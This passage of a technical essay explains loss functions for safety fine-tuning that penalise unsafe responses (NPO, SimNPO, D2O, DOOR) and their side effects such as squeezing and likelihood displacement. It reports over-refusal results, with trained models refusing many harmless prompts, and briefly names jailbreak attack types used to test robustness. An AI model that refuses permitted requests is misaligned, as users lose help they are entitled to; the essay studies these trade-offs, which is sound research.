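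The loss has no lower limit either. In the dog example, the answer recommending a sleeping tablet had a log-probability of −60, or a probability of about 10⁻²⁶. Lowering the log-probability to −160 reduces the loss by 100, and lowering it to −260 reduces the loss by another 100, although no user would ever have seen the answer even at −60. The same parameters produce all of the model's other text, so these useless reductions can make that text worse.

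Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result catastrophic collapse. They study machine unlearning, which tries to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data. Their main test is TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They teach a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model about all the authors, then try to make it forget some of them. When they used gradient ascent to remove 1% of the authors, forgetting was best at the sixth training step and then got rapidly worse, and the model ended up writing gibberish. Stopping early would help, but the right time to stop varied from task to task with no clear pattern.

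In a similar test, *Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model's general usefulness fell from 0.62 to 0.00. A common remedy is a retain loss, which trains the model on ordinary data at the same time so that it keeps its other abilities. Adding one raised usefulness to 0.56, but the model still failed the test of forgetting.

Gradient ascent on unsafe responses doesn't always cause a collapse. When Duan and colleagues applied it to the human-labelled unsafe responses in PKU-SafeRLHF, the harmfulness score of their Alpaca model fell only from 1.36 to 1.21. They describe this as catastrophic unlearning, but the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 38.61 before and 38.63 afterwards, and a collapsed model would have lost far more. The model seems hardly to have changed, perhaps because the learning rate was low or training was short.

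### A push that fades

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, negative preference optimisation (NPO), comes from removing the chosen response from the DPO loss. Let r be the unsafe response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. The loss for one response is

loss = −(2/β) × log σ(−β × log r)

and its gradient is

∇ loss = w × ∇ log π(y_u|x), with w = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

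NPO's gradient has the same direction as in gradient ascent but is multiplied by the weight w. At the start, r is 1, so w is also 1. As the response becomes less likely, r^β and w both approach zero. The table shows w for several falls in log-probability, measured in nats (units of the natural logarithm).

| Fall in log-probability | Gradient ascent | NPO, β = 0.01 | NPO, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
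| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.013 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.00009 |

With a smaller β, NPO keeps pushing down the probability of a response for longer, and as β approaches 0 it becomes gradient ascent. The loss cannot go below zero (it starts at 13.9 when β = 0.1), so making an already improbable response even less likely reduces the loss only a little.

Suppose a step at full weight lowers the log-probability by 1. Gradient ascent then needs 50 steps to lower it by 50 and 100 steps to lower it by 100. NPO with β = 0.1 never stops lowering it, but slows so much that it needs about 760 steps to lower it by 50 and 110,000 to lower it by 100. Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this for logistic regression, a much simpler model, assuming the training examples have little in common. In their result, the distance from the starting point grows in proportion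 to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO.

The proof assumes plain gradient descent, but the TOFU experiments used AdamW, which largely cancels any shrinkage that affects all gradients equally. The fading weight should therefore matter more when the loss also contains a retain term, because the ordinary data determine more of each step as the NPO gradient shrinks.

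The experiments fit this account. When the task was to forget 10% of the authors, NPO with a retain loss was the only method that passed the forgetting test and kept most of the model's usefulness. A stronger retain loss even improved forgetting, up to a point. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the retain loss preserves the general form of an answer while NPO removes the facts. The model gave fluent but wrong answers about the forgotten authors.

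### Which responses need the push

Fan and colleagues point out that NPO's weight is close to 1 for every response early in training, so NPO begins much like gradient ascent. In their tests, models lost more usefulness in the first few passes with NPO than with SimNPO, their own variant.

They also object to measuring progress against the reference model. This matters for safety training because unsafe responses differ greatly in their initial likelihood. Suppose two unsafe answers are each 50 tokens long, one with a log-probability of −20 and the other with −200. The model might write something close to the first, but it would practically never write the second. NPO starts both with a weight of 1 and keeps lowering their probabilities until each is far below its own starting point.

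SimNPO drops the reference model and uses the average log-probability per token:

loss = −(2/β) × log σ(−(β/n) × log π(y_u|x))

where n is the number of tokens. The two answers average −0.4 and −4 per token. With β = 1, SimNPO pushes about 22 times as hard on the likelier one. On TOFU, with 5% of the authors to forget, SimNPO scored 0.99 for forgetting, where 1 means that the test cannot distinguish the model from one that never saw the data. NPO scored 0.79. The two were almost equal in usefulness, at 0.58 and 0.57.

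A method that succeeds at unlearning may not succeed at safety training, because the two have different aims. A model can pass an unlearning test by inventing a birthplace for an author it was trained to forget. But safety training also has to teach the model what to say instead of recommending a sleeping tablet for the neighbour's dog, and NPO provides no examples of good answers.

Results from safety experiments are mixed. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) tests NPO as a comparison method on three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Average attack success rates were between 3% and 7%, but the models refused between 55% and 90% of harmless prompts on average in tests of over-refusal. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that NPO on harmful responses alone did not work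 well even after much tuning, so the main results leave it out. Few papers mention the baselines they abandon, so published comparisons may make NPO look easier to use than it is.

### The model's own answers as anchors

Duan and colleagues' method, Distributional Dispreference Optimization (D2O), has the model supply the missing good answers. It compares each human-labelled unsafe response with K answers that the model generated itself, which act as anchors. Human-preferred responses, which these researchers consider too noisy, play no part. The loss is

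loss = −log σ(β × A − α × U)

where U is the change in the unsafe response's log-probability relative to the reference model, and A is the average of the same quantity over the K anchors. The general method allows a different reference model for each part, but in the experiments both are the original Alpaca model, with K = 11 and α = β = 0.1. At these settings, D2O is DPO with an average over eleven answers in place of one chosen response. The penalty and the anchors still share a weight, as the two comparisons do in Adversarial DPO.

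Averaging matters because some anchors are themselves harmful. Suppose two anchors have margins over the unsafe response that, multiplied by β, are 4 and −2. DPO would treat them as separate pairs with weights of 0.02 and 0.88. D2O averages the two values to get 1, so both anchors have a weight of 0.27. An anchor that resembles the unsafe response will probably become less likely along with it and end up with the low margin. DPO would then put the most weight on raising the harmful anchor's probability, whereas D2O gives it much less weight. But under D2O, a good anchor with a low margin also gets less weight.

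The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model. Lower values are better for harmfulness, and higher values for helpfulness. The last column shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's, with ties not counted as wins.

| Training | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | GPT-4 preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.36 | −11.86 | – |
| Gradient ascent on unsafe responses | 1.21 | −12.01 | 20.1% |
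| Unsafe responses alone, NPO-type loss | −0.91 | −13.49 | 34.3% |
| Imitating self-generated answers alone | −1.44 | −13.53 | 40.7% |
| DPO, same data as D2O | −2.97 | −11.88 | 52.4% |
| DPO, full human-labelled collection | −3.16 | −13.28 | 40.2% |
| D2O | −4.27 | −13.17 | 61.8% |
| D2O, anchors sampled without moral instructions | 1.09 | −12.45 | 21.8% |

D2O was the least harmful and kept its MMLU score, but its helpfulness fell from −11.86 to −13.17. DPO on the same data lost almost no helpfulness, so averaging the anchors reduced harmfulness by 1.30 points more than DPO did, and helpfulness by 1.29 more. The two scales may not be comparable, but when GPT-4 judged answers on both qualities, it chose the D2O model's more often.

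D2O depends heavily on instructing the model to avoid harm when sampling the anchors, although Duan and colleagues present it as alignment using only human-labelled negative examples. Without such instructions, harmfulness fell only to 1.09 (last row of the table), so the model was barely safer than before training.

The unsafe responses do contribute to safety. Used alone with an NPO-type loss, they lowered harmfulness by 2.27, much more than when Duan and colleagues combined them with uninstructed anchors, presumably because raising the probability of Alpaca's own harmful answers cancels much of the penalty. Imitating the instructed answers alone lowered harmfulness by 2.80 but also cut the MMLU score to 27.03. D2O lowered harmfulness by 5.63, slightly more than the sum of the two separate effects. On this evidence, the penalty and the good examples contributed about equally.

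The models that scored harmfulness and helpfulness were both trained on data from the PKU-SafeRLHF family, so they may overrate any method trained on PKU-SafeRLHF. However, a small human evaluation gave similar results. Two annotators compared responses to 200 prompts and judged D2O less harmful than DPO on the full collection and about as helpful.

Better anchors mainly improved helpfulness. On Phi-3-mini, a smaller model from Microsoft, Duan and colleagues added answers that the model had corrected and GPT-4o had checked. Harmfulness barely changed, from −15.13 to −15.35, while helpfulness rose from −2.16 to 0.78. Helpfulness was poor with only a few anchors. Results were best with nine, so the method requires a lot of extra sampling for every prompt.

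### Penalising words with similar meanings

The losses described so far penalise the exact tokens of an unsafe response. A model can reduce such a loss by replacing "tablet" with "pill", which is just as unsafe for the dog. In *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses*, Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2025) try to prevent this by taking the meanings of words into account. They reason that training should need fewer examples if each one also discourages responses with similar meanings.

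Lu and colleagues use the *earth mover's distance* in their penalty. This measure treats a probability distribution as piles of earth, one for each possible next token. The distance between two distributions is the least work needed to turn one set of piles into the other, where work is the amount of earth multiplied by how far it moves. They measure how far apart two tokens are by the angle between their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. Tokens with related meanings tend to have similar embeddings.

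At each position in an unsafe response, training increases the earth mover's distance between the model's predictions and the unsafe token. For example, say the unsafe token is "tablet", with made-up distances of 0.2 to "pill" and 0.9 to "neighbour". If the model moves a probability of 0.6 from "tablet" to "pill", the earth mover's distance grows by 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. If it moves the 0.6 to "neighbour" instead, the distance grows by 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. A penalty on "tablet" alone would be the same for both moves. The earth mover's distance also has a maximum, so training can't increase it indefinitely.

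An exact earth mover's distance usually takes a lot of computation, so Lu and colleagues maximise a lower bound. This bound is the squared distance between the unsafe token's embedding and the probability-weighted average embedding of the model's predictions. The bound seems unnecessary here because the target is a single token. All the probability has to move to that token, so the exact distance is just the average distance from it. The bound also has the side effect of rewarding predictions that concentrate on tokens with similar embeddings.

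Lu and colleagues add the penalty during supervised fine-tuning. The training data are 20,000 ordinary examples from Alpaca and up to 1,000 unsafe responses. They get the unsafe responses by fine-tuning a copy of the base model on ordinary instructions, giving it harmful prompts and keeping the answers that OpenAI's Moderation API flags. The data contain no safe answers to harmful prompts.

The method is compared with a plain penalty, −log(1 − Q), where Q is the probability of the unsafe response. Q is presumably a per-token average, because the gradient would be practically zero for a whole response with a probability of 10⁻²⁶. A third method, Safety-Tuned Llamas, instead imitates safe answers that a stronger model wrote for the same harmful prompts. The table shows each model's total number of harmful responses to 518 prompts across four test sets.

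| Model | Harmful prompts in training | Plain penalty | Earth mover's distance | Imitating safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Llama 7B | 300 | 12 | 4 | 50 |
| Llama 7B | 100 | 55 | 5 | 80 |
| Llama 13B | 1,000 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Llama 13B | 300 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| Llama 13B | 100 | 74 | 6 | 75 |

Taking account of meaning made little difference with 1,000 unsafe responses, but with only 100 it produced over 90% fewer harmful responses than the plain penalty. Most of that gap comes from one test set, I-CoNa, so the advantage may be smaller for other kinds of harm.

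These results depend heavily on the Moderation API, which was used both to select the training examples and to classify responses as harmful or safe. It missed nearly all the unsafe items in Ji and colleagues' tests, so the true number of harmful responses could be much higher. The model may also have learned to avoid mainly what the API detects. A second classifier did give the trained models low harmfulness scores, which is somewhat reassuring.

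The penalty didn't noticeably reduce the quality of ordinary answers. On AlpacaEval, which tests how well models follow instructions, GPT-4o mini chose the 7-billion-parameter model's answers over an older OpenAI model's 57.4% of the time. The figure was 56.1% with ordinary fine-tuning and 54.5% with the plain penalty.

Over-refusal was harder to avoid. As training made the models safer, they refused more of the harmless prompts in XSTest, although Lu and colleagues had expected that a model that had seen no refusals of harmful prompts might refuse fewer. The trade-off between safety and over-refusal followed much the same curve as for the models that imitated safe answers. Examples of refusals therefore can't be the only cause of over-refusal. A penalty alone seems to cause it too, probably because the model learns to associate certain words in a prompt with answers to avoid.

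Lu and colleagues tried to correct this association by adding 3,335 harmless prompts containing words from the harmful ones, such as "kill" in a question about stopping a computer program, along with full answers from another model. The 7-billion-parameter model was less safe with the extra data than without it. When they increased the weight of the penalty to compensate, the model began giving answers that were not in English. They suspect that the machine-written answers caused this, but the heavier penalty is at least as likely a cause. The problem appeared with both losses once the penalty was heavier, and pushing the model strongly away from English text could well lead it to write in other languages.

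### Training the refusal separately

Zhao and colleagues, whose method of generating unsafe responses came up earlier, use a loss that includes an example of what the model should say. Zhao and colleagues call it Dual-Objective Optimization for Refusal (DOOR). It adds supervised training on a refusal to an NPO penalty on the harmful response:

loss = −log π(y_s|x, start of y_u) − (2/β) × log σ(−β × log r)

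Here y_s is the safe response, usually a refusal. The first term often includes the opening words of the harmful response in the input. In the dog example, the model might see the question followed by "You could crush a" and learn to continue with a refusal. The length of the opening varies at random. Many attacks get the model to begin a harmful answer, which it then tends to continue, so this training aims to teach it to stop partway.

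To preserve general ability, Zhao and colleagues mix in ordinary Alpaca examples:

total loss = α × DOOR loss + (1 − α) × ordinary fine-tuning loss

#### The case against DPO's shared weight

DPO could use the same refusals and harmful responses as pairs. Zhao and colleagues argue that it would train the refusals too weakly, because a single weight controls how strongly it raises the refusal's probability and lowers the harmful response's. That weight depends only on the margin, which is the gap between how much the two log-probabilities have changed from the reference model. Suppose the harmful response's log-probability has fallen by 50 and the refusal's hasn't changed. With β = 0.1, the weight is about 0.007, so DPO almost stops raising the refusal's probability. That particular harmful response is now very unlikely, but the model may be no more inclined to refuse.

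In DOOR, the NPO weight would also be small by then (0.013), but it applies only to the harmful response, so training on the refusal continues at full strength. Zhao and colleagues say that the effective learning rate for the refusal is always 1, but this is true of only one part of the gradient. The rest of the gradient cancels that part once the refusal is nearly certain, as in any supervised fine-tuning. The push on the refusal therefore fades when the model has learned to refuse, which is an advantage over DPO, where it can fade just because the harmful answer has become rare.

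A second criticism of DPO is that it doesn't directly discourage responses outside the pair. In supervised training, raising the probability of one response lowers that of all the others. DPO raises one response and lowers another with equal strength, so the effects on other responses cancel in the gradient. Training may then accidentally make a third answer, such as a different harmful one, more likely. In DOOR, these effects stop cancelling as the NPO weight fades, so raising the probability of the refusal also lowers that of the alternatives.

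Zhao and colleagues' formula overstates this benefit early in training because it omits the factor of 2 in the NPO loss. With that factor included, if the refusal follows the plain prompt, the first training step pushes the refusal up as strongly as it pushes the harmful response down, so the wider effects cancel exactly, as they do in DPO. DOOR's advantage appears only as the harmful response becomes less likely.

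#### Weighting the words that matter

A refusal contains a few decisive words and many routine ones. A variant called W-DOOR gives more weight to decisive tokens, such as "Sorry" at the start or "However" at the point where an answer changes direction. The weight on each token is

[π*(token) / π_ref(token)]^(1/τ)

where π* stands for an ideally safe policy and τ controls how much the weights vary. Zhao and colleagues approximate π* with a model trained by DPO. If that model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.8 where the reference model gives it 0.2, the weight at τ = 1 is 4. A word that both models find equally likely has a weight of 1. So although Zhao and colleagues criticise DPO as a training loss, they still rely on it to identify the words that matter in a refusal.

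W-DOOR also applies the NPO penalty to each harmful token separately. In the original DOOR loss, a large fall in the probability of a few tokens can reduce the weight for the whole response, even if the other tokens are as likely as before. Separate weights keep the penalty from weakening on tokens that haven't yet become less likely.

#### How well it resists attacks

The tests used Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, open models from Google and Meta. Zhao and colleagues report that DOOR substantially reduced attack success rates and that token weighting improved resistance further. The clearest gains were against attacks that supply the beginning of a harmful answer and attacks that append optimised text to a prompt. Gains were weaker against attacks that build up to a harmful request over several turns.

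This pattern makes it hard to credit the NPO penalty with all of the improvement. Attacks that supply the beginning of an answer closely resemble the partly harmful beginnings used in the refusal training, so that training should help against them even without a penalty. It is less useful against attacks that build up gradually over several turns. Resistance to appended text is better evidence of general robustness, because the training data contain no such text.

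The ordinary Alpaca examples partly protect DOOR against the damage that gradient ascent causes, which Zhao and colleagues also observed in a smaller experiment. They protect less against over-refusal, because few of them sound dangerous. A model can learn to answer them and still refuse a harmless question about killing a computer process. Preference pairs in which a needless refusal is the rejected response, like NVIDIA's, could teach it to distinguish such questions from harmful ones.

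The NPO term only measures the probability of particular harmful answers, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as unlearning harmful knowledge. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, found that a model's safe behaviour still depended on a small set of neurons after safety training with NPO.

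## Where the removed probability goes

Penalising an unsafe response makes it less likely but doesn't determine which other responses become more likely. Because the probabilities of all possible responses add up to one, others must gain whatever the penalised one loses. These may be good answers, refusals, stock phrases or other unsafe answers. Which responses gain depends on how likely the penalised response was initially and on how closely the model's internal representation of it resembles that of the chosen response.

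### One step on a softmax

At each position, a language model gives every possible next token a raw score z, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

For a penalised token y, this gives

log p_y = z_y − log Σ_j exp(z_j)

The derivative of log p_y is 1 − p_y with respect to the token's own logit, and −p_i with respect to the logit of any other token i. Training that pushes log p_y down moves the logits the opposite way. With step size η,

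z_y falls by η × (1 − p_y)

z_i rises by η × p_i, for every other token i

When a gradient step penalises a token, the most likely of the other tokens gains the most probability. The step also shifts the proportions among the other tokens towards those that were already more likely, whereas deleting the penalised token and rescaling the rest would preserve them.

Suppose a model is answering the question about the neighbour's barking dog and has written "You could try". The next word might be "talking" (to the neighbour), "keeping" (a log), "calling" (the council) or "drugging" (the dog). The table shows invented probabilities before and after one step with η = 1.

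| Next word | Before | After penalising "drugging" | After penalising "talking" |
|---|---|---|---|
| talking | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| keeping | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| calling | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| drugging | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.01 |

Penalising "drugging" concentrates probability on "talking", the most likely word. "Drugging" loses less than 0.01, but "talking" gains 0.09, and more than 90% of that gain comes from "keeping" and "calling", which are both harmless. Penalising "talking" spreads probability more evenly, because "talking" loses some and every other word gains some.

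Let S be the sum of the squared probabilities, which is 0.44 here. After a small step, a token other than the penalised one gains probability only if its own probability is above S − p_y, where p_y is the probability of the penalised token. This threshold explains the difference between penalising "drugging" and penalising "talking". In the first case it is 0.43, and only "talking" is above it. In the second it is negative, so every other word gains. If one token already has a probability of 0.95, S is about 0.9, and penalising any rare token lowers the probability of every token except that one.

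### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this concentration the squeezing effect. They prove that, in a model in which only the final layer learns, the penalised option always loses probability and the most likely of the other options always gains it. They also report that the effect tends to be stronger when the distribution is already peaked and when the penalised option is already unlikely. The rule above reproduces both tendencies.

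DPO also pushes the chosen response up, which partly protects against squeezing. While the two responses share the same text so far, the effects on all other tokens cancel, so the chosen token's logit rises by η, the rejected token's falls by η, and the others don't change. Once the responses diverge, the model predicts their next tokens from different text, and the upward push no longer exactly offsets the effects of the downward push. A loss on the unsafe response alone has no upward push to offset them. NPO's fading weight doesn't help at first either, because it starts at full strength however unlikely the response already is.

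Ren and Sutherland used DPO to train Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs. They tracked the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, of paraphrases of both, and of unrelated text. Nearly all of these fell during training, including the log-probability of the chosen response.

The removed probability went to tokens that were already the most likely under the model. Ren and Sutherland took the model's most likely token at each position in the chosen response and summed the log-probabilities of these tokens. The total rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. For comparison, supervised fine-tuning raised the log-probability of the chosen response itself from −130 to −90. The most likely tokens don't necessarily form a sensible answer together, since each one continues the chosen text and not the most likely token before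 it. The rise in their total shows that the model was concentrating probability on tokens that were already likely, whether or not anyone had preferred them.

In these experiments, the rejected responses came from existing data sets, so the model often gave them low probability. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) similarly finds that, in models that also process images, squeezing occurs when the rejected response is an "easy negative", one that the model already separates well from the chosen response. The loss on such a pair is small, but training still lowers the rejected response's probability, which can do damage.

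Ren and Sutherland's remedy is to fine-tune the model on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones are less unlikely. The resulting model was slightly worse than the usual one before DPO, but after four passes of DPO its answers won 69% of the comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude. With unsafe responses, though, this remedy first teaches the model to write them. Kim and Lee's fine-tuning also teaches the model to write toxic replies, but only after the control token, so it may do little to make those replies more likely without the token.

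#### How much probability moves

*Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) measured the effect on Pythia-410M, a small open model, with Anthropic's preference data. DPO lowered the log-probability of the chosen responses by 11.90 and that of the rejected responses by 26.35, while the model's most likely tokens gained 5.85. The chosen responses became about 150,000 times less likely, yet training looked successful because the margin between chosen and rejected responses grew by 14.45. The rest of the distribution fell by 24.76 according to the paper's text, but by 27.55 according to its table of results for unrelated responses.

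Mouiche and Bahi's remedy weakens the push on a rejected response that is already unlikely. They multiply its term in the DPO margin by

g = σ(50 × (s − 0.10))

where s is the geometric mean of the probabilities of its tokens. A response that averages 0.20 per token keeps 99% of its term, one at 0.10 keeps half, and one at 0.02 keeps about 2%. In a second version, s is the tenth percentile of the token probabilities and the threshold is 0.005, so that a few very unlikely tokens are enough to weaken the push.

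The table shows changes in log-probability on Pythia-410M. IPO is a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed margin instead of an ever larger one.

| Training | Margin | Chosen responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| Fine-tuning on both responses, then DPO | +8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Gated DPO, average token probability | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |
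| Gated DPO, tenth percentile | +8.90 | +1.30 | −3.86 |

Gating produced a margin about 40% smaller than DPO's, but it stopped the chosen responses from losing probability. Ren and Sutherland's remedy did not stop that loss, though unrelated responses lost somewhat less probability. IPO achieved most of the improvement without using the probability of each rejected response, so preventing the margin from growing without limit may matter as much as identifying the unlikely responses.

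The tenth-percentile version raises a similar doubt. Its gate never drops below 0.44 and stays under 0.5 whenever s is under the threshold. It roughly halves the push for many responses, so a constant factor of one half might work nearly as well. Mouiche and Bahi tested DPO-Shift, which applies one factor to every rejected response, and the chosen responses still fell by 10.60, but that result depends on the factor.

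Squeezing also varies widely between models. With the same Anthropic data, DPO lowered the log-probability of the chosen responses by 6.24 on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and by only 0.06 on a Llama model of the same size. Developers can't tell whether a model has this problem without tracking these log-probabilities.

Mouiche and Bahi did not test the trade-off between safety and helpfulness. With GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 as judges, the gated models' answers won 52% to 69% of comparisons, but on only 30 prompts. Gating also poses a risk for safety training, because an unsafe answer may be unlikely after an ordinary prompt but likely after an adversarial one. If training uses the ordinary prompt, the gate would weaken the penalty on that answer because its probability is low.

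### When penalties keep answers varied

Research on mathematical reasoning seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained models either on right answers alone, making them more likely, or on wrong answers alone, making them less likely. Their main model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, wrote eight answers to each of 7,500 problems from the MATH data set, and a program checked the results.

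They scored the models by Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 measures ordinary accuracy. Pass@256 also depends on how varied the answers are, since a model that makes the same mistake 256 times gains nothing from the extra attempts.

| Training | MATH, Pass@1 | MATH, Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% |
| Right answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% |
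| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% |
| Both, with GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% |

Training on wrong answers alone raised accuracy almost as much as GRPO did and did not lower Pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts. Training on right answers alone lowered Pass@256 by 5.7 points. On AMC23, a set of competition problems, Pass@256 stayed at 100% with wrong answers and fell to 92.5% with right ones. The entropy of the model's predictions, which measures how spread out they are, stayed close to its original level with wrong answers alone and fell quickly with right answers alone.

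#### Why the results differ

Zhu and colleagues' negatives are answers the model has just written. An answer with probability 0.60 turns up sixty times as often as one with probability 0.01, so most penalties fall on likely mistakes. In the softmax example, this is like penalising "talking", which spreads probability out. Ren and Sutherland studied fixed responses from other sources, which training penalises no matter how rarely the model would write them.

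The loss matters too. Zhu and colleagues analyse a loss that lowers the probability of a wrong token, whereas DPO and NPO work with log-probabilities. The derivative of p_y is p_y times the derivative of log p_y, so every change to the logits shrinks by that factor:

z_y falls by η × p_y × (1 − p_y)

z_i rises by η × p_y × p_i, for every other token i

Penalising "drugging" with this loss leaves all four probabilities almost unchanged, at 0.60, 0.25, 0.14 and 0.01. Penalising "talking" still broadens the distribution, to about 0.51, 0.31, 0.16 and 0.01. The loss makes hardly any update when the penalised option is already unlikely, so it can't take much probability from the other options.

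PPO and GRPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithms, lack this second protection. They divide a token's current probability by its probability when it was sampled. The two are equal at the first update, so the division cancels the factor p_y and restores the log-probability push. Unlikely tokens are still rare in the samples, but when one occurs in a wrong answer, it gets the full penalty.

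Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPS*, argue that squeezing therefore limits reinforcement learning as well. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, Pass@128 on a hard competition did not keep rising with more training. To counter this, they alternated GRPO with a stage in which the model imitates its own sampled answers, favouring less likely ones. On one set of competition problems, this raised a smaller model's Pass@128 by ten points over GRPO alone. The gain is evidence that GRPO had made the answers too narrow, but it doesn't show that penalties were responsible, because GRPO also rewards right answers. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, such rewards were enough to reduce variety.

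More direct evidence comes from *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025), which varied the penalty on different tokens within wrong answers. Stronger penalties on high-probability tokens raised entropy, and stronger penalties on low-probability tokens lowered it, as in the softmax example. Even an answer the model wrote itself contains some unlikely tokens, so sampling from the model reduces squeezing but doesn't remove it.

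#### A partial replication

Tang and colleagues also repeated the comparison of right and wrong answers on three models, with mixed results. Training on wrong answers alone again kept entropy higher than training on right answers alone, but on Qwen2.5-Math-7B its Pass@32 was only about as good as that of DAPO, a relative of GRPO that uses both kinds of answer. On a DeepSeek model that had already learned to reason from a larger one, training on either kind alone made reasoning worse.

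The third model, Qwen3-8B-Base, did not improve steadily when trained on wrong answers alone, and it eventually produced garbled characters. Tang and colleagues explain that the penalty kept moving probability away from likely tokens until irrelevant ones became common. A broader distribution is useful only if the tokens that gain probability are sensible. The best ratio they tried gave right answers half the weight of wrong ones, so some positive examples were still necessary.

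#### From mathematics to safety

Zhu and colleagues' result depends on the model having a good alternative to its mistakes. Their untrained model solved 63.2% of MATH problems in one attempt and 96.9% in 256 attempts, so when a penalty made a wrong answer less likely, a correct one could usually gain probability. An assistant that already refuses most harmful requests is in a similar position. But if a model complies with a certain kind of request 95% of the time, the most likely alternative to one unsafe answer may well be another unsafe answer.

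Safety data also differ in where the negatives come from. When negatives are sampled from the model during training, the penalty for a mistake stops once the model no longer makes it, because there are no new examples to penalise. With a fixed collection of unsafe responses, the losses in earlier sections keep pushing down the log-probability of those responses even when the model would almost never write them. Most methods that penalise unsafe responses use a fixed collection, so Ren and Sutherland's experiments are the closer guide for them. The mathematical results apply better to a system that keeps sampling from the current model and penalises whatever a reliable safety classifier flags.

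Finally, Pass@256 measures only whether answers are correct, not how else they differ. A model could keep finding the right number while its explanations became more alike, and that loss of variety would matter in a chatbot.

### When training to refuse makes refusals rarer

Sampling both responses from the model avoids many unlikely negatives, but it often produces two responses that are nearly the same. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used pairs sampled this way to try to teach Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests, but both models ended up refusing less often.

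The prompts came from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal. A refusal was preferred to a non-refusal, and a reward model chose between two responses of the same type. After one pass of DPO over roughly 370 pairs (about a dozen training steps), Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on prompts the models had not trained on.

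In response to one prompt for an email to recruit retired women into a pyramid scheme, Llama originally wrote two short refusals that differed by only a few words, but after training it wrote the email.

Over 70% of the pairs contained two refusals, because the models already refused most requests. In these pairs, DPO lowered the probability of a safe refusal only because the other refusal was preferred. The log-probability of the chosen refusals also fell, by an average of 48.1 for Llama and 59.2 for Gemma. Razin and colleagues call this drop in the chosen response's probability *likelihood displacement*. They consider it benign if similar answers gain the probability, and catastrophic if answers with the opposite meaning do.

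Razin and colleagues used the highest learning rate at which the loss still ended lower than it began, and their data contained only harmful requests. A lower learning rate or data that included harmless requests might have done less damage. But the loss had fallen by the end, so a developer who checked only the loss would have seen no sign of trouble.

#### How the chosen response can fall

Squeezing alone does not explain this fall. In the softmax calculation, a DPO step at a shared position raises the chosen token's logit and lowers the rejected token's, so the chosen token must gain probability. Razin and colleagues prove that for a single-token response, the chosen token can't lose probability as long as the model's internal representation of the prompt stays fixed, but training a real model changes that representation.

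Before predicting a token, the model summarises the text so far in a list of numbers h, called a hidden embedding. Each possible token has a list of its own, W, and its logit is the product W · h (multiply the matching numbers and add up the results). To raise the chosen token's logit relative to the rejected token's, DPO moves h in the direction W_chosen − W_rejected. This changes the logit of any token in proportion to

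W · (W_chosen − W_rejected)

Suppose training prefers "No" to "Never". Take made-up lists of two numbers, where the first is positive for agreement and the second is positive for plain wording:

| Token | W | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (−2, 1) | 0 |
| Never (rejected) | (−3, −1) | −5 |
| Yes | (2, 1) | +4 |

The difference between "No" and "Never" is (1, 2). Both tokens express disagreement, so the difference reflects only that "No" is plainer and slightly less negative. "Yes" is as plain as "No" and not negative, so its logit rises the most. If the probabilities start at 0.8 for "No" and 0.1 for each of the others, they end at about 0.13 for "No" and 0.87 for "Yes". DPO has widened the margin between "No" and "Never" by 5, as intended, but the model now agrees with a statement it was supposed to reject. The example leaves out changes to W, which would favour "No".

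Razin and colleagues observed this when they trained OLMo-1B on a single prompt with "No" as the chosen token and "Never" as the rejected one. The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 on average. After five steps, "Yes" had gained 0.40. By step 25, however, nearly all the probability had moved to a lower-case "no", which means the same as the chosen token. Gemma-2B switched to agreement in a similar way in only a few of its ten runs, so catastrophic displacement can occur even in the simplest setting but doesn't always.

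#### Scoring pairs by similarity

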